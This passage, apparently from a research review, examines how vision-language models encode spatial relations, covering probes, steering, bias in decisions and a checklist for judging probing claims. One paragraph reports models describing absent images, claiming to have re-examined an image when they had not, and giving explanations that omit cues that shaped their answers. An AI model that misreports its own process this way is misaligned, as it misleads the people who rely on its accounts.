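In other studies, a readout of the picture's features is accurate, but the model's answers are poor. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, connected four vision encoders to the same language model, without retraining the encoders, and compared the model's answers with what they could read directly from the encoder. With the DINOv2 encoder, the results on two of their six tasks were:

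| | Direct readout | Model's answers | Blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Match a marked point to one of four in another image | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |

They tested three explanations. The first was that information is lost on the way to the answer, but for most encoders and tasks the direct readout stayed accurate through the projector and most layers of the language model. The second was that the questions were badly worded, but training up to ten extra vectors to put in front of the question improved accuracy only slightly. The third was that the language model itself was at fault. To test this, they retrained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million values each time, and retraining the language model generally helped most. They conclude that the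 language model fails to use visual information that is easily available to it.

However, the comparison favours the direct readout. To match points, the researchers compared the encoder's features at the exact positions of the marked points, while the model first had to find the marks in the image. After retraining, the language model attended more to these marks, so finding them may have been a large part of the difficulty. For depth, the researchers had trained the readout network on another set of images, but the model had to do the task without such training.

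Improvement after training is also weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Liao and colleagues trained the neurons that seemed to encode "above" and "below", and accuracy rose sharply. They discarded the experiment because training random neurons in the same layers worked almost as well. About 300 examples were enough to teach the task, whichever neurons they trained.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five labelled nodes connected by arrows, a setting closer to block scenes. The model identified the colour of an arrow 80.6% of the time, but its direction only 53.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Linear probes could still predict the direction better than chance. Probes on the vision encoder were barely above chance, and the clearest signal appeared at the words in the question that name the nodes.

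Some of Yoshida and colleagues' first probes scored almost perfectly by reporting a colour present in an image patch, regardless of which node it belonged to. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without the node or arrow in question and training the probe to answer "none" for them. Block studies could do the same with scenes that have no UPS block.

The rule for success still needs a better baseline. It compares each layer's score at its best position with chance. A test set for arrow direction has 200 diagrams, so if 500 positions contained no information and made independent errors, the best would typically score about 61%. The extra answer "none" lowers scores, because it is always wrong in the test diagrams. A probe with shuffled labels, scored at its own best position, would account for both effects.

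The researchers also replaced the activations at positions where the probes did well. For colours and shapes, this lowered the model's accuracy far more than replacing activations at random positions did. For arrow direction, it changed almost nothing, but the model's accuracy was already near chance and had little room to fall, so this experiment can't show whether the model uses the direction information the probes found.

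### Rival explanations of the gap

A model can also use the relation and still give the wrong answer. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* writes the model's score for "hazard" as

*S* = *b* + Δ*r* + noise

where *r* is 1 if a construction worker is near an excavator and 0 if the worker is far away. The model answers "hazard" when *S* is above zero. Suppose *b* is 3 and Δ is 2. The score is then 3 for a distant worker and 5 for a near one, so the model reports a hazard both times, even though the distance changes its score in the right direction.

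The real models behaved much like this. In 355 pairs of scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored the near scene higher 79% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 73%, but they called 74% and 100% of the far scenes hazardous. Seeing a worker and an excavator together affected the scores 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as the distance between them. Basing Qwen's decision partly on its own representation of the distance raised the share of far scenes it correctly cleared from 36% to 58%, and it still caught the same share of near ones. A block study can check for such a bias by comparing the scores for two arrangements of the same blocks, even if the final answer is the same for both.

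Another explanation, from Wang and Xu, is that information about position affects the answer only at certain layers and tokens and with certain prompts. In InternVL3-8B, steering at the object's name had its largest effect at layer 12, where it raised the rate of intended answers by 11 percentage points more than random steering did. Steering at the last input token had its largest effect, 46 points, at layer 20. The prompt to think step by step nearly removed the effect at the name but left the effect at the last token in place. Someone who had tested only the name would have concluded that the model doesn't use the position.

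Wang and Xu also found an attention head in InternVL3-8B that seems to suppress the effect at the name. Disabling it raised the effect from 9.5 to about 16 points with the step-by-step prompt, and no other head in that layer made a comparable difference. They found no such head in LLaVA-OneVision. They relied on earlier work for evidence that models encode position, so their experiments show when steering changes an answer, but not how often a model that answers wrongly had encoded the correct position.

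*Beyond Semantics* (2025) locates the problem earlier. It proposes that image token vectors are so large that they mask the much smaller position signals when the language model compares tokens. Rescaling the vectors improved spatial reasoning. If this is right, a probe can still read the position because it can learn to ignore the large components, but the language model has more trouble ignoring them.

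In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved the answers of several model families, without training, by highlighting the image regions that the deep layers had attended to. This supports the view that models underuse evidence they have found. But *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) weakened the visual features of three models and found that the language model could largely recover the lost performance, so the language model isn't always the weak part.

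Each of these explanations may be right for different tasks, and they predict different results for blocks. If the model's decision is biased, changing the threshold should narrow the gap. If a route is blocked, changing the prompt should narrow it, and if the vectors are too large, rescaling them should. A researcher who finds a gap for "mirror" can try all three changes on the same scenes.

### When a probe or an edit fails

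A failed probe is just as easy to overinterpret. A linear probe can miss handedness even if the model has encoded every block's position, and averaging can remove the information about which block is where. Yoshida and colleagues likewise warn that a signal may be nonlinear or spread over several positions, in which case their probes would miss it.

Failed edits need the same caution, because the direction that best predicts a property isn't always one the model relies on. When Liao and colleagues removed their probe's above-below direction from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy only fell from 58.5% to 57.7%. When they instead removed the difference between the average activations for "above" and "below", accuracy fell to 50.0%. For depth in Qwen3-VL-8B, reversing the signal along the probe's direction had no effect, whereas reversing four other components together raised accuracy by almost 60 points.

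A failure is stronger evidence when the same method succeeds on something similar. For example, the blank-image result for above and below is convincing partly because left-right accuracy fell to chance in the same test.

### What can be learned about closed models

Outside researchers can't probe or edit closed models, but they can still test them with blank pictures, opposite arrangements and covered blocks, because these tests require only the models' answers.

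*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of visual illusions, proposes a suitable standard. A reliable model should change its answer when an edit to the image reverses the truth, and keep it when the edit doesn't. Many of the models tested gave the same answer even after the truth had changed. With blocks, a researcher can show the UPS block on one side of the Nvidia block in one picture and on the other side in a second, and require both answers to be right, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. A third picture, with the same arrangement as one of the first two but a different table colour, tests whether the model keeps its answer when it should.

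Asking a closed model what it saw is a poor substitute for examining its internals. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites studies in which models described images that were absent, or said they had looked at an image again when they had not. Models' written explanations also often omit cues that influenced their answers, more so when the cues are in images than in text.

A closed model's behaviour can show that it uses the picture and applies "mirror" correctly to new scenes. If the model fails, its behaviour can't show whether its activations contained the right answer. Probing an open model doesn't answer that question for the closed model, because even the ten models Wang and Xu tested, which have at most 32 billion parameters, differ in where and when position affects the answer.

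### A checklist for published probing claims

| What to check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Did the probe beat shuffled labels, a word count and a control task? | Mistaking uneven labels, revealing wording or memorising for information about the scene |
| Did the test use new blocks and layouts, with related scenes kept together? | Mistaking recognition of familiar scenes for a general ability |
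| Did the researchers choose the layer and token on separate data? | Reporting the luckiest of many scores |
| Does the probe fail with a blank picture? | Reading the question instead of the scene |
| Do the model's answers change with a blank picture and with the opposite arrangement? | Mistaking a good guess from the wording for sight |
| Are the results balanced, or given separately for each answer? | Mistaking a habit of giving one answer for skill or for inversion |
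| Do people agree with the labels? | Mistaking a different meaning of "front" for a failure to see depth |
| Did an edit beat random edits, and does its effect reverse with the question? | Mistaking a push towards a word for a change to the represented scene |
| If the model answers wrongly, do its scores still differ between paired scenes? | Mistaking a biased decision for unused information |
| If a probe or an edit failed, did the same method work on a similar property? Did anyone try other tokens, separate blocks and a nonlinear probe? | Mistaking a failed method for missing information |
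| Is the claim about the model that the researchers probed? | Extending results from small open models to closed ones |
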